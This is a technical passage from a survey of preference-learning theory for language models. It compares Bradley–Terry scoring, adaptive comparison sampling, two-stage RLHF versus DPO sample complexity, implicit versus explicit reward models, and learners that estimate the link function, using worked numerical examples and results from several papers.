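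Their estimator gives each model a score. The target scores are the Bradley–Terry scores whose predicted win probabilities come closest to the true ones, so they exist even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. With only two models, a score of zero for the second and an estimate m̂ of the first model's chance of winning, the corrected score of the first is

log( m̂/(1 − m̂) ) + (z − m̂)/( m̂(1 − m̂) )

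With more models, the estimator also divides the correction by the known probability of choosing the pair. Suppose the estimated win probability m̂ is 0.6 and the true probability is 0.7. The uncorrected score is 0.41 and the true score is 0.85. The correction adds 0.42 on average, giving 0.82. Some error remains because the correction is linear, while the score is a curved function of the win probability.

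The remaining error grows with the square of the error in m̂, so Roy and colleagues require the error in m̂ to shrink faster than t^(−1/4), where t is the number of comparisons so far. Its square then shrinks faster than t^(−1/2), too fast to affect the final rate. The condition applies to the prompt with the largest error, but many flexible methods can meet it, including kernel methods and, under suitable conditions, neural networks.

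Under this condition, the loss in expected score is of order T^(−1/2), and no sampling rule can achieve a better exponent in the worst case. But with five models and win probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, one constant in the upper bound exceeds 40 million, so the theorem is little help in estimating how many comparisons a real project would need or how many adaptive sampling would save.

The experiments are more informative on that point. In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, adaptive sampling with a separate logistic regression for each pair had a lower loss than uniform sampling in every scenario. Three existing rules for choosing informative pairs sometimes did worse than uniform sampling. Roy and colleagues then replayed three sets of recorded comparisons and measured how often the learned policy agreed with the judges:

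- **MT-Bench**, with six models and eight categories of question. After 100 comparisons, adaptive sampling reached nearly 80% agreement, while uniform sampling was only slightly better than chance.
- **Chatbot Arena**, with about 33,000 recorded comparisons. Adaptive sampling again did substantially better.
- **LMArena-140K**, restricted to the five models with the most comparisons. After 300 comparisons, the two methods performed about equally, and neither was much better than chance.

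MT-Bench has 120 combinations of category and model pair, more than the number of comparisons in the test, so the policy could succeed only because a joint Bradley–Terry model shared information across pairs. In the last dataset, the models were so evenly matched within each category that the adaptive rule sampled almost uniformly. Adaptive sampling thus saved labels only when some models were clearly better than others.

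### What a win probability leaves out

A win probability does not measure how much better the winning response is. Suppose the reference policy always earns a reward of 0 and the Bradley–Terry model holds. One policy always earns 1, and another earns 5 on 40% of prompts and −1 on the rest. The second has the higher expected reward, 1.4, but wins only 56% of comparisons with the reference, while the first wins 73%. Maximizing win probability and maximizing expected reward lead to the same policy when some policy in the class gives the best response to every prompt, as Xu and colleagues assume. They can lead to different policies when the class is too small, or when the KL penalty forces a compromise.

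When no scalar reward exists, the win probability still gives each response a single score, but the score depends on the opponent. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time, and the reference policy gives B a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. The win probabilities are 0.71 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.29 for C, so the best policy without a penalty always answers A. Yet C, which has the lowest score, beats A 80% of the time. If the reference policy gave C the 0.8 instead, the best response would be B. Roy and colleagues' scores have the same limitation. With equal weights on all pairs, they rank each model by its average win probability against the others, so adding or removing a model can change which one comes first.

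Nash learning from human feedback avoids a fixed opponent because its goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, that policy chooses each response with probability one third. Xu and colleagues suggest extending their estimator to this setting, which would require estimating win probabilities between any two policies instead of only against the reference policy.

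## Whether a reward or a policy takes fewer comparisons to learn

Two-stage RLHF and DPO can fit the same comparisons under the same Bradley–Terry model, so a developer choosing between them would want to know which needs fewer labels. The published rates seem to favor one or the other depending on the amount of data, mostly because the analyses use different features or measures of error. Once these match, the remaining question is whether the reward is simpler than the policy that is optimal for it.

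### The first systematic comparison

Nika and colleagues made the first systematic comparison in 2024. They assumed a reward between 0 and 1 that is linear in d_R features, and a log-linear policy with d_P features. They measured how far each method's expected reward falls below that of the best possible policy, excluding the KL penalty, and split this gap into an estimation error and a regularization bias.

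Apart from constants, the estimation error is √(d_R/n) for two-stage RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO. The table gives both errors for 100 reward features, 100 policy features and β = 0.1.

| Comparisons | Two-stage RLHF, √(d_R/n) | DPO, d_P/(βn) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.316 | 1.000 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

On these figures, two-stage RLHF is better with little data and DPO is better with a lot. Nika and colleagues add that language models are usually trained on fewer comparisons than they have features, which would favor two-stage RLHF. But when n is smaller than the number of features, both terms exceed 1, which is the most any policy can lose here, so neither bound is informative. The full bounds also multiply both terms by a coverage factor, which is at least about 5 for 100 features of the assumed size.

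The KL penalty causes the regularization bias, which remains even with unlimited data. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0.8, and the reference policy chooses the best response 1% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal penalized policy chooses it only 7% of the time, and its expected reward is 0.19 below the maximum. This gap is far larger than either estimation error at a million comparisons. At β = 0.01, the optimal penalized policy chooses the best response almost every time.

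Lowering β increases DPO's estimation error, though, because β is in the denominator. At a million comparisons, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises DPO's error term from 0.001 to 0.010, which equals the term for two-stage RLHF. Nika and colleagues recommend setting β near √(d_P/n), which is 0.01 here. DPO's rate is then √(d_P/n), and the two methods' rates differ only in the number of features.

### One policy with two bounds

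The difference in the table comes from the proofs, not from the methods. If the reward and the policy use the same features, the two methods return the same policy. Shi and colleagues accordingly find no difference in sample complexity in this setting. Both columns therefore describe the same policy, and its estimation error is at most of the order of the smaller number in each row.

The proof for two-stage RLHF multiplies the error in the reward by the difference between the learned policy and the best one. It treats the policy difference as a constant, so the product shrinks only as fast as the reward error, at a rate of √(d_R/n). But the policy difference also shrinks, since it is roughly the reward error divided by β. Including this gives a rate of d_R/(βn), consistent with the quadratic relation between reward error and penalized gap. The DPO proof gets the faster rate directly because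 it uses the curvature of the objective.

Nika and colleagues support the slower rate for two-stage RLHF with a lower bound from Zhu and colleagues. That bound is about reward without a penalty, and it holds for any learner that uses the comparisons, including DPO, so it can't show that either method is better.

Their optimization rates have the same problem. The rates for the reward model and DPO differ tenfold at β = 0.1, but this is not a real difference in speed. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the bound on the squared error by 1 − 1/n for the reward model and by 1 − β/n for DPO. With 10,000 comparisons, halving the bound therefore takes about 6,900 steps for the reward model and 69,000 for DPO. The second stage of RLHF adds few steps, since its bound shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 per step. With shared features, however, DPO follows exactly the same path as reward fitting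 if its step size is larger by a factor of 1/β², and the step size that Nika and colleagues chose for DPO already scales this way.

The two methods can need different numbers of comparisons when the reward and the policy have different numbers of features. If the reward has 10 and the policy has 100, the bounds on the penalized gap are 10/(βn) and 100/(βn), so DPO needs ten times as many comparisons to reach the same bound. Nika and colleagues expect such a mismatch in tasks with many steps, where a simple reward can require a complicated policy. They extended their bounds to environments without randomness to cover this case, but took the numbers of features as given.

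They also considered a true reward that no linear function matches. Two-stage RLHF then has an additional error of up to 2e, where e is the largest error of the best linear reward. For DPO, the additional error is at most the smaller of 2e and a multiple of

β · KL( best log-linear policy ‖ best policy )

Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO can make this term vanish by lowering β as n grows. That works only if the KL divergence stays bounded, and it often grows as β falls. In the earlier example where raters like medium-length answers best, the rewards for short, medium and long answers were 0, 1 and 0. If the policy can only favor longer or shorter answers, its best option is to keep the three equally likely. The product of β and the divergence then rises from 0.56 to 0.66 as β falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Fitting the policy directly avoids the reward model's error only if the policy class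 contains the best policy or one close to it.

### When one of the classes is too small

Shi and colleagues worked out which method reaches the higher penalized value with unlimited data, for each combination of adequate and inadequate classes.

| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the best policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | Two-stage RLHF, or equal |
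| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No | Equal if the two classes match, otherwise either |

One construction, illustrated here with answer lengths, proves that each method can be strictly better than the other. Suppose raters give short and long answers a reward of 1 and medium answers 0. The reference policy is uniform, β is 0.1, and every pair of lengths is equally common in the data. As in the earlier example, the comparisons cancel out, so a linear function of length gets a slope of zero.

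If the policy must be linear in length but the reward model is unrestricted, DPO learns nothing from these comparisons and keeps the reference policy, whose penalized value is 0.67. Two-stage RLHF learns the true reward and reaches a value of 0.89, either by nearly always giving long answers or by nearly always giving short ones. If instead the reward model must be linear and the policy is unrestricted, two-stage RLHF fits a flat reward and stays at 0.67, while DPO divides its probability between short and long answers and reaches the maximum of 0.96.

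Shi and colleagues prove that new comparisons do not always help DPO when its policy class is too small, even with a sampling scheme designed to make online DPO follow the true objective. When the reward and policy classes are both inadequate but match each other, online DPO can outperform both two-stage RLHF and ordinary DPO.

If both classes are inadequate and do not match, the method with the larger class can still do worse. The proofs use rather artificial cases. In one, the reward class contains every implicit reward that the policy can express and one more, yet two-stage RLHF does worse than DPO by about 0.000005. In another, the reward class has a single member, so two-stage RLHF learns nothing from the data, but that member happens to give a policy with a value of 0.73, against 0.67 for DPO's. These examples rule out a general ranking of the methods but don't show which one usually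 does better.

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions by comparing two-stage RLHF with online DPO on GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters. They first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of questions and answers with safety labels. They used an existing model that scores harmlessness as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of the network, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

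Two-stage RLHF did better than online DPO when the policy was weak and the reward model was accurate, but worse when the reward model was weak and the policy was full. Online DPO also did better when both were weak, which Shi and colleagues attribute to how weak the reward model was. When both were adequate, two-stage RLHF gained a clear advantage as the researchers scaled up the rewards. Online DPO's objective only approximates the true one, and the approximation gets worse for large rewards.

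These results fit the theory, but they don't show which method needs fewer labels, because in the runs with an accurate reward, two-stage RLHF was given the true reward and didn't have to learn it from comparisons. The theory is less convincing as an explanation of some older results. Shi and colleagues suggest that DPO beat PPO in the movie-review experiment of Rafailov and colleagues because the reward model was weak, but DPO also won there when PPO had the true reward.

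### Why a policy may be harder to learn than a reward

Swamy and colleagues argued that a policy is harder to learn than a reward because the best token at each step depends on how the response could continue. Shi and colleagues expressed this idea in terms of sample complexity.

A small example shows what the policy must learn. A response has two tokens, the first either A or B and the second either C or D. It earns 1 if the second token is C and 0 otherwise, so the first token has no effect on the reward. But the reference policy follows A with C 90% of the time, and follows B with C only 10% of the time. At β = 1, the value of starting with each token is

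log( 0.9 · e + 0.1 ) = 0.93 for A, and log( 0.1 · e + 0.9 ) = 0.16 for B

If the reference policy starts with A half the time, the best policy does so 68% of the time. The reward model can leave out the first token, but the policy has to assign a probability to starting with A, and that probability depends on the reference policy as well as on the reward.

This extra term is the soft value function. It can destroy a simple structure in the reward, as it does in a two-token task that Shi and colleagues built. The first token has d features, but only k of them directly affect the reward. The second token's features include a quantity that depends on all d features of the first. A reward model can get this quantity from the second token, so it has to learn only k nonzero weights for the first. A policy's probabilities for the second token must sum to 1, so anything that depends only on the first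 token cancels. The policy therefore has to represent the quantity in its choice of first token, which generally takes all d weights.

The error here is the mean squared error in the reward differences between the compared responses. The table gives the bounds for d = 1,000 and k = 20, again without constants.

| Learner | Bound | 100,000 comparisons | 7 million comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, searching all sets of k features | k · log d / n | 0.0014 | 0.00002 |
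| Reward model, penalizing large weights | √(k · log d / n) | 0.037 | 0.0044 |
| DPO | d / n | 0.010 | 0.00014 |

At 100,000 comparisons, the best bound for reward learning is about seven times smaller than DPO's. This does not prove that DPO is worse, because DPO's bound is only an upper bound at that sample size. The matching lower bound requires on the order of d² · log d comparisons, about 7 million here. With that many, the theorem proves the sevenfold difference, up to constants.

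Even then, the proof covers only a reward learner that considers every set of 20 features out of 1,000, and there are about 3 × 10^41 such sets. The practical alternative adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. Its bound is worse than DPO's at both sample sizes, and is better only below about 7,200 comparisons, where there is no lower bound for DPO to compare it with. Such penalties often have faster rates under extra conditions, so a better proof might close this gap.

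The lower bound also applies to fewer estimators than its wording suggests. Shi and colleagues state it for any estimator of the DPO model, but two-stage RLHF produces a policy from the same class with a smaller error. The bound covers only learners that treat all d policy weights as unknown, as ordinary DPO does. The reward learner is given the correct weights for the second token and can calculate how that token's features depend on the first. A policy learner with the same information could subtract the known part and search for only k weights. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they tailored the estimators to the task.

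Their result for the final policy is weaker still. The penalized gap is at most √(k · d · log d / n) for two-stage RLHF and at least d²/n for DPO. At 7 million comparisons, these bounds are 0.140 and 0.143. With more data, DPO's lower bound falls below the upper bound for two-stage RLHF, and the theorem no longer shows that two-stage RLHF has the smaller gap. The reason, as in the 2024 comparison, is that the proof for two-stage RLHF does not use the fact that the gap shrinks with the square of the reward error. Using it would give a bound of about k · d · log d / n, or 0.020 at 7 million comparisons, and restore the sevenfold difference.

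How much sparsity could reduce the number of comparisons depends on how sparse real rewards are. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Yao, He and Gastpar in which a reward model worked well with 4.2% to 7.5% of its weights nonzero. With 1,000 features, that sparsity would reduce the number of comparisons by a factor of about 2 to 3.5, even for the exhaustive search. The theorems cover only two-token responses. The argument plausibly extends to longer responses, because their value function is at least as complicated, but nobody has yet proved a rate for them.

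Shi and colleagues tested whether reward learning needs less data in practice by training GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, with separate labels for which answer was better overall and which was safer. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same starting model under the same settings, and all the models fitted at least 85% of their training labels. On both sets of labels, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the number of comparisons fell. This supports the claim that rewards take less data to learn, but the experiment did not test whether sparsity is the cause, and it compared the two rewards rather than the resulting policies.

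### DPO models as reward models

A DPO policy is always the best policy for its own implicit reward. If that reward ranks responses badly, the policy will tend to be poor too, so researchers can study DPO's data needs by using its implicit reward as a reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues did this with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024). They found that the implicit reward consistently did worse than an explicit reward model, which is trained to output a score.

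To find out why, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same data and loss (*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*). The table shows how often each kind ranked a pair of responses correctly, averaged over models, test sets and three random seeds.

| Training data | Test | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
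|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Reworded or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models did much better than implicit ones when the wording changed but the subject did not. Razin and colleagues attribute this to how each model computes its score. An explicit model applies a set of weights to the network's internal representation of the whole response. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so training that raises the score of one also raises the scores of the others. An implicit model adds up the log-probabilities of the specific tokens in the response. Making one token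 more likely takes probability away from others, including tokens that would express the same idea.

They prove an extreme version of this when responses are one token long and the internal representations are held fixed. For a given prompt, training then changes the implicit reward of every token outside the training data by the same amount, so the implicit model cannot learn to prefer one of these tokens to another, and its accuracy on them stays at 50%. An explicit model can rank them correctly if their representations separate good responses from bad ones.

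Razin and colleagues found an even larger failure in a simple experiment. They wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit models to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Learning to prefer the original phrases of agreement had made the implicit models favor new phrases of disagreement.

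Razin and colleagues also tested whether implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good responses as well as judge them. The task was to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. After training, a one-billion-parameter implicit model could not produce any correct routes, but it judged 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%.

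A DPO policy can rank answers correctly while almost never writing a correct one, because its implicit reward depends on how far a response's probability has risen relative to the reference policy, not on how high it is. Suppose the reference policy writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts. A policy that writes one about three times in a billion can give every correct answer a higher implicit reward than every incorrect one, by a margin of β. If judging answers is easier than writing them, that could still make DPO's policies worse, as Swamy and colleagues argue, but it does not explain why DPO's implicit reward is less accurate.

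Sensitivity to wording and a sparse reward both predict that explicit models will do better on familiar subjects. If the reason is that the reward is easier to estimate, DPO should catch up as comparisons accumulate. But if DPO depends too much on particular words, it may keep failing on new wording even when it fits the training data perfectly, as it did with the paraphrases. Razin and colleagues favor the second account and criticize the sparse-reward result for its unusual models and tailored estimator. Neither account explains why implicit models trained on chat were ten points more accurate than explicit ones on mathematics and code, which Razin and colleagues leave as an open question. They also did not vary the number of comparisons, so we can't tell from their results how much more data DPO would need to match an explicit reward model.

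## What estimating the link costs, and what assuming it costs

Two-stage RLHF and DPO both assume the logistic link, so comparing them cannot measure how much that assumption helps. Learners that avoid it, by estimating the link or by using only the ordinal information in the comparisons, may need more data.

Kallus analyzes both options. Two likelihood methods, PSPO and OSPO, estimate the link. PSPO finds, for each candidate policy, the increasing curve that best explains the labels, then picks the policy with the highest likelihood under its own curve. OSPO estimates how often the second response wins at each value of a candidate's index and uses that smoothed win rate as the link. RSPO maximizes the AUC and needs no curve.

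### What the guarantees cover

The rates below omit constants and describe the error in the index after the best rescaling. This error bounds the L1 distance from the best policy. The exponent p measures how rich the policy class is. The logarithm of the number of indices needed to approximate every index in the class to within ε grows like ε^(−p).

| Learner | Nuisance | Assumption about the link | Proven rate |
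|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | Logistic | n^(−1/2) for log-linear policies |
| PSPO | Best increasing curve for each policy | Increasing | Converges, but no rate |
| OSPO | Win rate at each index value for each policy | Smooth and nowhere flat | √(log n/n) for simple classes, n^(−1/4) at p = 2 |
| RSPO | None | Neither flat nor vertical anywhere | √(log n/n) for simple classes, n^(−1/12) at p = 2 |
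| Maximum score | None | Equals one half at zero, may vary between comparisons | n^(−1/3) for linear indices |

PSPO has no proven convergence rate because refitting the curve for every policy can make the likelihood very rough, a problem Klein and Spady noticed in Stephen Cosslett's 1983 version of the method. The lack of a proof does not mean that PSPO is slow.

Learning without a known link has two smaller drawbacks. First, the learner has to set the scale of its index from the KL limit. With m prompts, which need no labels, this adds an error of order √(log m/m) to the policy. Second, OSPO allows decreasing curves, so it can't distinguish an index from its reverse. It determines the sign afterwards by checking whether the index rises or falls with the labels. Under mild conditions, the probability of choosing the wrong sign falls exponentially with the number of labels.

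### Two ways to count a policy class

The p in the earlier table of RSPO's rates describes how fast the number of distinct orderings grows. The p in OSPO's theorem is based on a count of indices instead, so the two methods' rates at "p = 2" are not comparable until one count is converted into the other. Kallus proves a lemma that does this when the indices have bounded densities, meaning that they do not concentrate at any single value.

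To derive the conversion, suppose two indices differ by η in root mean square. For any cutoff c, they differ by more than c on at most a fraction η²/c² of comparisons. On the rest, they can order a pair differently only if its two values are within about 2c of each other, which is true of a fraction of order c of pairs. The total fraction of disagreements is therefore of order c + η²/c², which is smallest when c is about η^(2/3).

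The indices must therefore be within about ε^(3/2) of each other to agree on all but a fraction ε of pairs. If they disagree on at most 1% of pairs, that distance is about 0.001. Substituting ε^(3/2) for ε turns ε^(−p) into ε^(−3p/2), so an exponent of p for indices becomes 3p/2 for orderings. At p = 2, RSPO's exponent is 3 and its rate is n^(−1/12).

The table shows how many times as much data it takes to halve each bound, with p now counting indices for both methods.

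| p | OSPO | RSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Simple class | slightly over 4 | slightly over 4 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| 1/3 | 5.0 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 11 |
| 1 | 8 | 64 |
| 2 | 16 | 4,096 |

Part of RSPO's disadvantage comes from the conversion, because the lemma allows for the worst case, in which two indices differ greatly on a few comparisons and hardly at all on the rest. If the class can be approximated equally well at every comparison, the exponent stays at p, and halving RSPO's bound at p = 2 takes 256 times as much data instead of 4,096.

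OSPO needs a good estimate of the curve for every candidate policy, but its bound depends on the square of the estimation error, so the estimates do not have to be very accurate. An error that shrinks slightly faster than n^(−1/4) is enough to keep a rate of n^(−1/2). Kernel regression estimates the curve by averaging the labels of comparisons with similar indices. Kallus proves that, under mild conditions including a limit on how steep the curves can be, its largest error over all candidate policies is of order n^(−1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The square of that error shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), so estimating the curve does not change any of OSPO's figures in the table.

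All these figures are upper bounds, so they do not prove that either method learns faster. They also depend on realizability, without which PSPO, OSPO and RSPO may have three different target policies.

### The price of not knowing the curve

Comparing OSPO with a learner that knows the link is logistic better isolates how much the unknown link slows learning. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove a rate for such a learner. Their reward model is a neural network whose input is a fixed embedding of the prompt and response, a list of d numbers. If the true reward is a function of the embedding with s derivatives, the class of such functions has p = d/s. When very lopsided comparisons are rare enough, the error in the estimated reward differences is of order n^(−1/(2+p)), ignoring logarithmic factors.

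OSPO has the same exponent for p below 2. In these bounds, not knowing the link affects only the constants.

The richness of the class matters far more than whether the link is known. With two derivatives and a 1,000-dimensional embedding, p is 500, and halving the bound would take 2^502 times as much data even with the link known. Real reward models learn from far fewer comparisons than this rate implies, so they must benefit from structure that these bounds don't account for. A good representation of the responses can save a developer more labels than knowing the exact shape of the link.

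### A wrong link with unlimited data

Assuming the wrong link causes an error that no amount of data removes. The size of this error depends heavily on whether the learner fixes β or the KL divergence.

Kallus's experiments use a family of links that average two logistic curves, one shifted to the right by s and the other to the left:

Φ(u) = ½ · σ( 4(u − s) ) + ½ · σ( 4(u + s) )

One can think of half the raters as biased toward the first response and half toward the second. With s = 0, the link is a logistic curve four times as steep as usual. With s = 1.5, it looks like a staircase, and the better response wins 56% of the time at a reward difference of 1, 94% at a difference of 2 and 99.9% at a difference of 3.

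Suppose a prompt has three responses with rewards of 3, 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and all pairs are equally common. The best policy at β = 2 has a KL divergence of 0.19 from the reference policy. The table shows DPO's penalized gap with unlimited data, first with β fixed at 2 and then with the KL divergence fixed at 0.19.

| True link | Gap with β fixed | Gap with KL divergence fixed |
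|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic, four times as steep | 0.76 | 0 |
| Staircase, s = 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.013 |

The steeper logistic curve has exactly the right shape, but it does the most damage when β is fixed. DPO overestimates every reward difference by a factor of four and moves much too far from the untrained reference policy, ending with a lower penalized value than that policy. Fixing the KL divergence instead of β removes this error by correcting the scale, without estimating the link.

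The staircase distorts the rewards in a way that rescaling can't correct. The true reward difference between the first two responses is twice that between the last two, but in DPO's fit it is nearly ten times as large. With the KL divergence fixed, DPO still loses less than 2% of the improvement over the reference policy, because the fitted rewards are in the right order and the best response gets most of the probability. In this example, a learner that estimated the link would do better than DPO only if its own sampling error were below 0.013.

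Learners that do not assume a link can still perform worse because of its shape. On the staircase, labels for close pairs are almost pure noise. Sign-SZPO updates a policy by majority vote, and Zhang and Ying prove a bound for it with a term proportional to 1/( √slope · N^(1/4) ), where N is the number of votes per update and slope is the link's slope at zero. Going from s = 0 to s = 1.5 reduces this slope from 1 to about 0.01, which makes the term about ten times as large. Offsetting that increase takes about 10,000 times as many votes per update. Without them, Sign-SZPO would still move in the right direction on average, but very slowly.

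### Two experiments with a shifted link

Kallus ran one test on simulated data and another on a language model. In both, the reward was known and the labels came from links with different shifts.

| | Simulated data | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Small network choosing among 10 actions | Qwen3-0.6B |
| Input | 20 random numbers | Prompts from UltraFeedback |
| True reward | Set by a random network of the same design | Score from a Skywork reward model |
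| Comparisons | 1,000 | 5,000, of which each run used about 400 |
| Steepness of each logistic curve | 4 | 1 |
| KL limit | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Evaluation | 2,000 new inputs | 64 prompts from the training set |
| Repeats | 1,000 | 4 |

In the simulation, DPO and the three alternatives performed similarly when the link was logistic. As the shift grew, DPO's reward fell, while PSPO, OSPO and RSPO (in its trainable version, pairs-of-pairs DPO) held up better. The simulation was repeated 1,000 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The setup favored the theory, though, because the policy network had the same design as the network that set the reward, which guarantees realizability. The network has about 2,000 parameters, twice the number of comparisons, so the test also shows that estimating a curve can help even when data is limited.

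The language-model test showed the same broad pattern, but PSPO and OSPO were noisy and pairs-of-pairs DPO was the most stable. Kallus attributes this to training, because pairs-of-pairs DPO has a simple logistic loss, while the other two must keep updating an estimated curve as the policy changes. Each run had only 25 parameter updates of 16 comparisons each, so OSPO estimated its curve from at most about 400 past comparisons, using index values that it did not recompute as the policy changed. PSPO refitted its curve only once every 50 gradient steps. Kallus also mixed 5% of a logistic curve into both estimates to keep the gradients from vanishing, which was not necessary in the simulation.

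The links probably helped too, since the loss in pairs-of-pairs DPO has the right target only under a logistic link. In the simulation, no logistic curve comes close to the staircase link. In the language-model test, each curve was only a quarter as steep, and Kallus scaled the reward differences to a standard deviation of 1. With those settings, a logistic loss is nearly right at a shift of 1.5. The better response wins 65%, 80% and 90% of the time at reward differences of 1, 2 and 3, while a logistic curve with a slope of 0.7 gives 67%, 80% and 89%, and the KL limit corrects for the slope.

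Another reason pairs-of-pairs DPO was stable is that it starts out as ordinary DPO. Before training, every index is zero, and both losses give every comparison in a batch equal weight. The losses differ only as the indices grow, and the indices had little time to grow in 25 updates. The batches also held only four comparisons, so 4 of the 16 terms in the loss paired a comparison with itself, which amounts to DPO with the index doubled.

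Kallus describes the language-model test as small and advises reading it qualitatively. It used four repeats and 64 evaluation prompts, too few to establish how much a better link would increase reward. The simulation is stronger evidence that a badly wrong link hurts DPO. The language-model test mainly shows that estimating the link during training is difficult.

Kallus also proposes a compromise that might be easier to train. It fits an initial policy, estimates the curve once from that policy's indices, then holds the curve fixed and trains as in DPO. This needs one curve instead of one for every candidate policy. The method has no proven rate yet, partly because PSPO, the suggested source of the initial policy, has none.

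### The defense that only the order matters

Sun and colleagues argue that the exact link is unimportant because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, a property they call order consistency. Any increasing transformation of the true reward picks the same best response, even if it predicts the wrong win probabilities. On this view, Bradley–Terry is one convenient way to learn the order, and other methods may work as well or better.

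Their alternative is to split each comparison into two records, label the winner 1 and the loser 0, and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single response. The predicted log-odds serve as the reward. The classifier ignores which responses were compared with each other, so it estimates a response's chance of beating a typical opponent.

Sun and colleagues tested this in more than 12,000 runs, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and a fine-tuned version of each. The prompts came from Anthropic's datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness, and existing reward models supplied the true rewards. For each test prompt, the learned reward model picked the best of 500 responses, and the researchers measured the true reward of its choice.

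The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, and their performance fell less as the labels became noisier. Bradley–Terry models did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

This result is surprising because the simulated labels followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The win probability was always a logistic function of the reward difference, and only its steepness varied. The model with the correct likelihood still did worse than one with an incorrect likelihood, so the right link doesn't always matter most when data are limited and noisy. But because the link was always logistic, the experiment doesn't show that Bradley–Terry models perform well when the link has a different shape.

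Picking the best of 500 responses also depends only on their order. A KL-penalized policy depends on the size of the reward differences as well, because it divides probability among the responses. In the three-response example, the correct order was enough for nearly all the improvement when the KL divergence was fixed. When β was fixed, an error of scale made the policy worse than no training, even though the order was perfect. The argument from order is therefore strong for best-of-N selection and reasonable under a KL limit, but it fails for ordinary DPO at a fixed β.

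The supporting theorem is also hard to apply to human data. It guarantees nearly the right order only if the model agrees with the labels more than 85% of the time. The higher of the two agreement rates that Korbak and colleagues list for human annotators is 72%. If two raters agree that often, no model can match individual labels more than about 83% of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't cover datasets with ordinary levels of disagreement.

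### How far real choices depart from the logistic curve

Kallus and Sun et al. each chose the link used in their experiments, so the results do not show which link describes human preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning theory text, treats Bradley–Terry as a local approximation to a more complex process. It lists ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, raters' expertise and disagreement about values as other influences on the labels, but gives no measurements of their effects.

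These influences require different methods. Suppose all raters share the same rewards, but half are careful, with a logistic slope of 4, and half are careless, with a slope of 0.5. If response A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, then A beats B 80% of the time, and B beats C equally often. A logistic curve would predict that A beats C 94% of the time, but A actually wins 87%. The combined link is not logistic, but it is increasing and the same for every comparison, so PSPO, OSPO and RSPO can handle it. Only maximum score can handle raters who are reliable on some topics and careless on others, as in the earlier example of jokes and medical answers.

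Disagreement about values is a deeper problem, because it means there is no single reward to learn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling labels from different people produces a single score that depends on how the comparisons were sampled and on the learner's label model and loss, rather than a neutral "human preference". DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model.

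A more flexible link doesn't help here. Suppose 60% of raters value A above B by 2, and the other 40% value B above A by 5. B has the higher average reward, but under a logistic link for each rater, A wins 53% of comparisons. Any learner that assumes a shared reward and an increasing link will rank A above B.

Researchers could measure the link's shape by collecting many labels on each pair among three responses, A, B and C. Under a logistic link, the log-odds that A beats B and that B beats C add up to the log-odds that A beats C. Large departures from this rule are easy to detect. On Kallus's staircase, two win rates of 56% imply a third of 62% under a logistic link, but the true rate is 94%, and about 20 labels per pair would reveal the difference. Small departures are much harder to detect. If the first two rates are 73%, a logistic link predicts 88% for the third and a probit link predicts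 89%, and telling these apart takes about 8,000 labels per pair. Typical preference datasets compare each pair only once, so they can't support this test directly.

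## How coverage and fresh data change the rates

A learner with a fixed dataset can learn only about the responses in it. Its convergence rate therefore includes a coverage factor, which is large when the data contain few of the responses that the best policy would give.

Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, with rewards of 1 and 0. The reference policy picks A only 1% of the time, while the best policy at β = 0.2 picks it 60% of the time. If both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, only 2% of the pairs compare A with B. The rest compare a response with itself, which gives no information about which response is better. After 50 comparisons, there is a 37% chance that the data contain no comparison of A with B.

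Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average penalized gap after n comparisons of pairs from the reference policy is about 154/n for large n. If the pairs came from the best policy, 48% of them would compare A with B, and the gap would be about 6.4/n. Both gaps shrink as 1/n, but reducing the gap to 0.01 takes about 15,400 comparisons from the reference policy and about 640 from the best policy.

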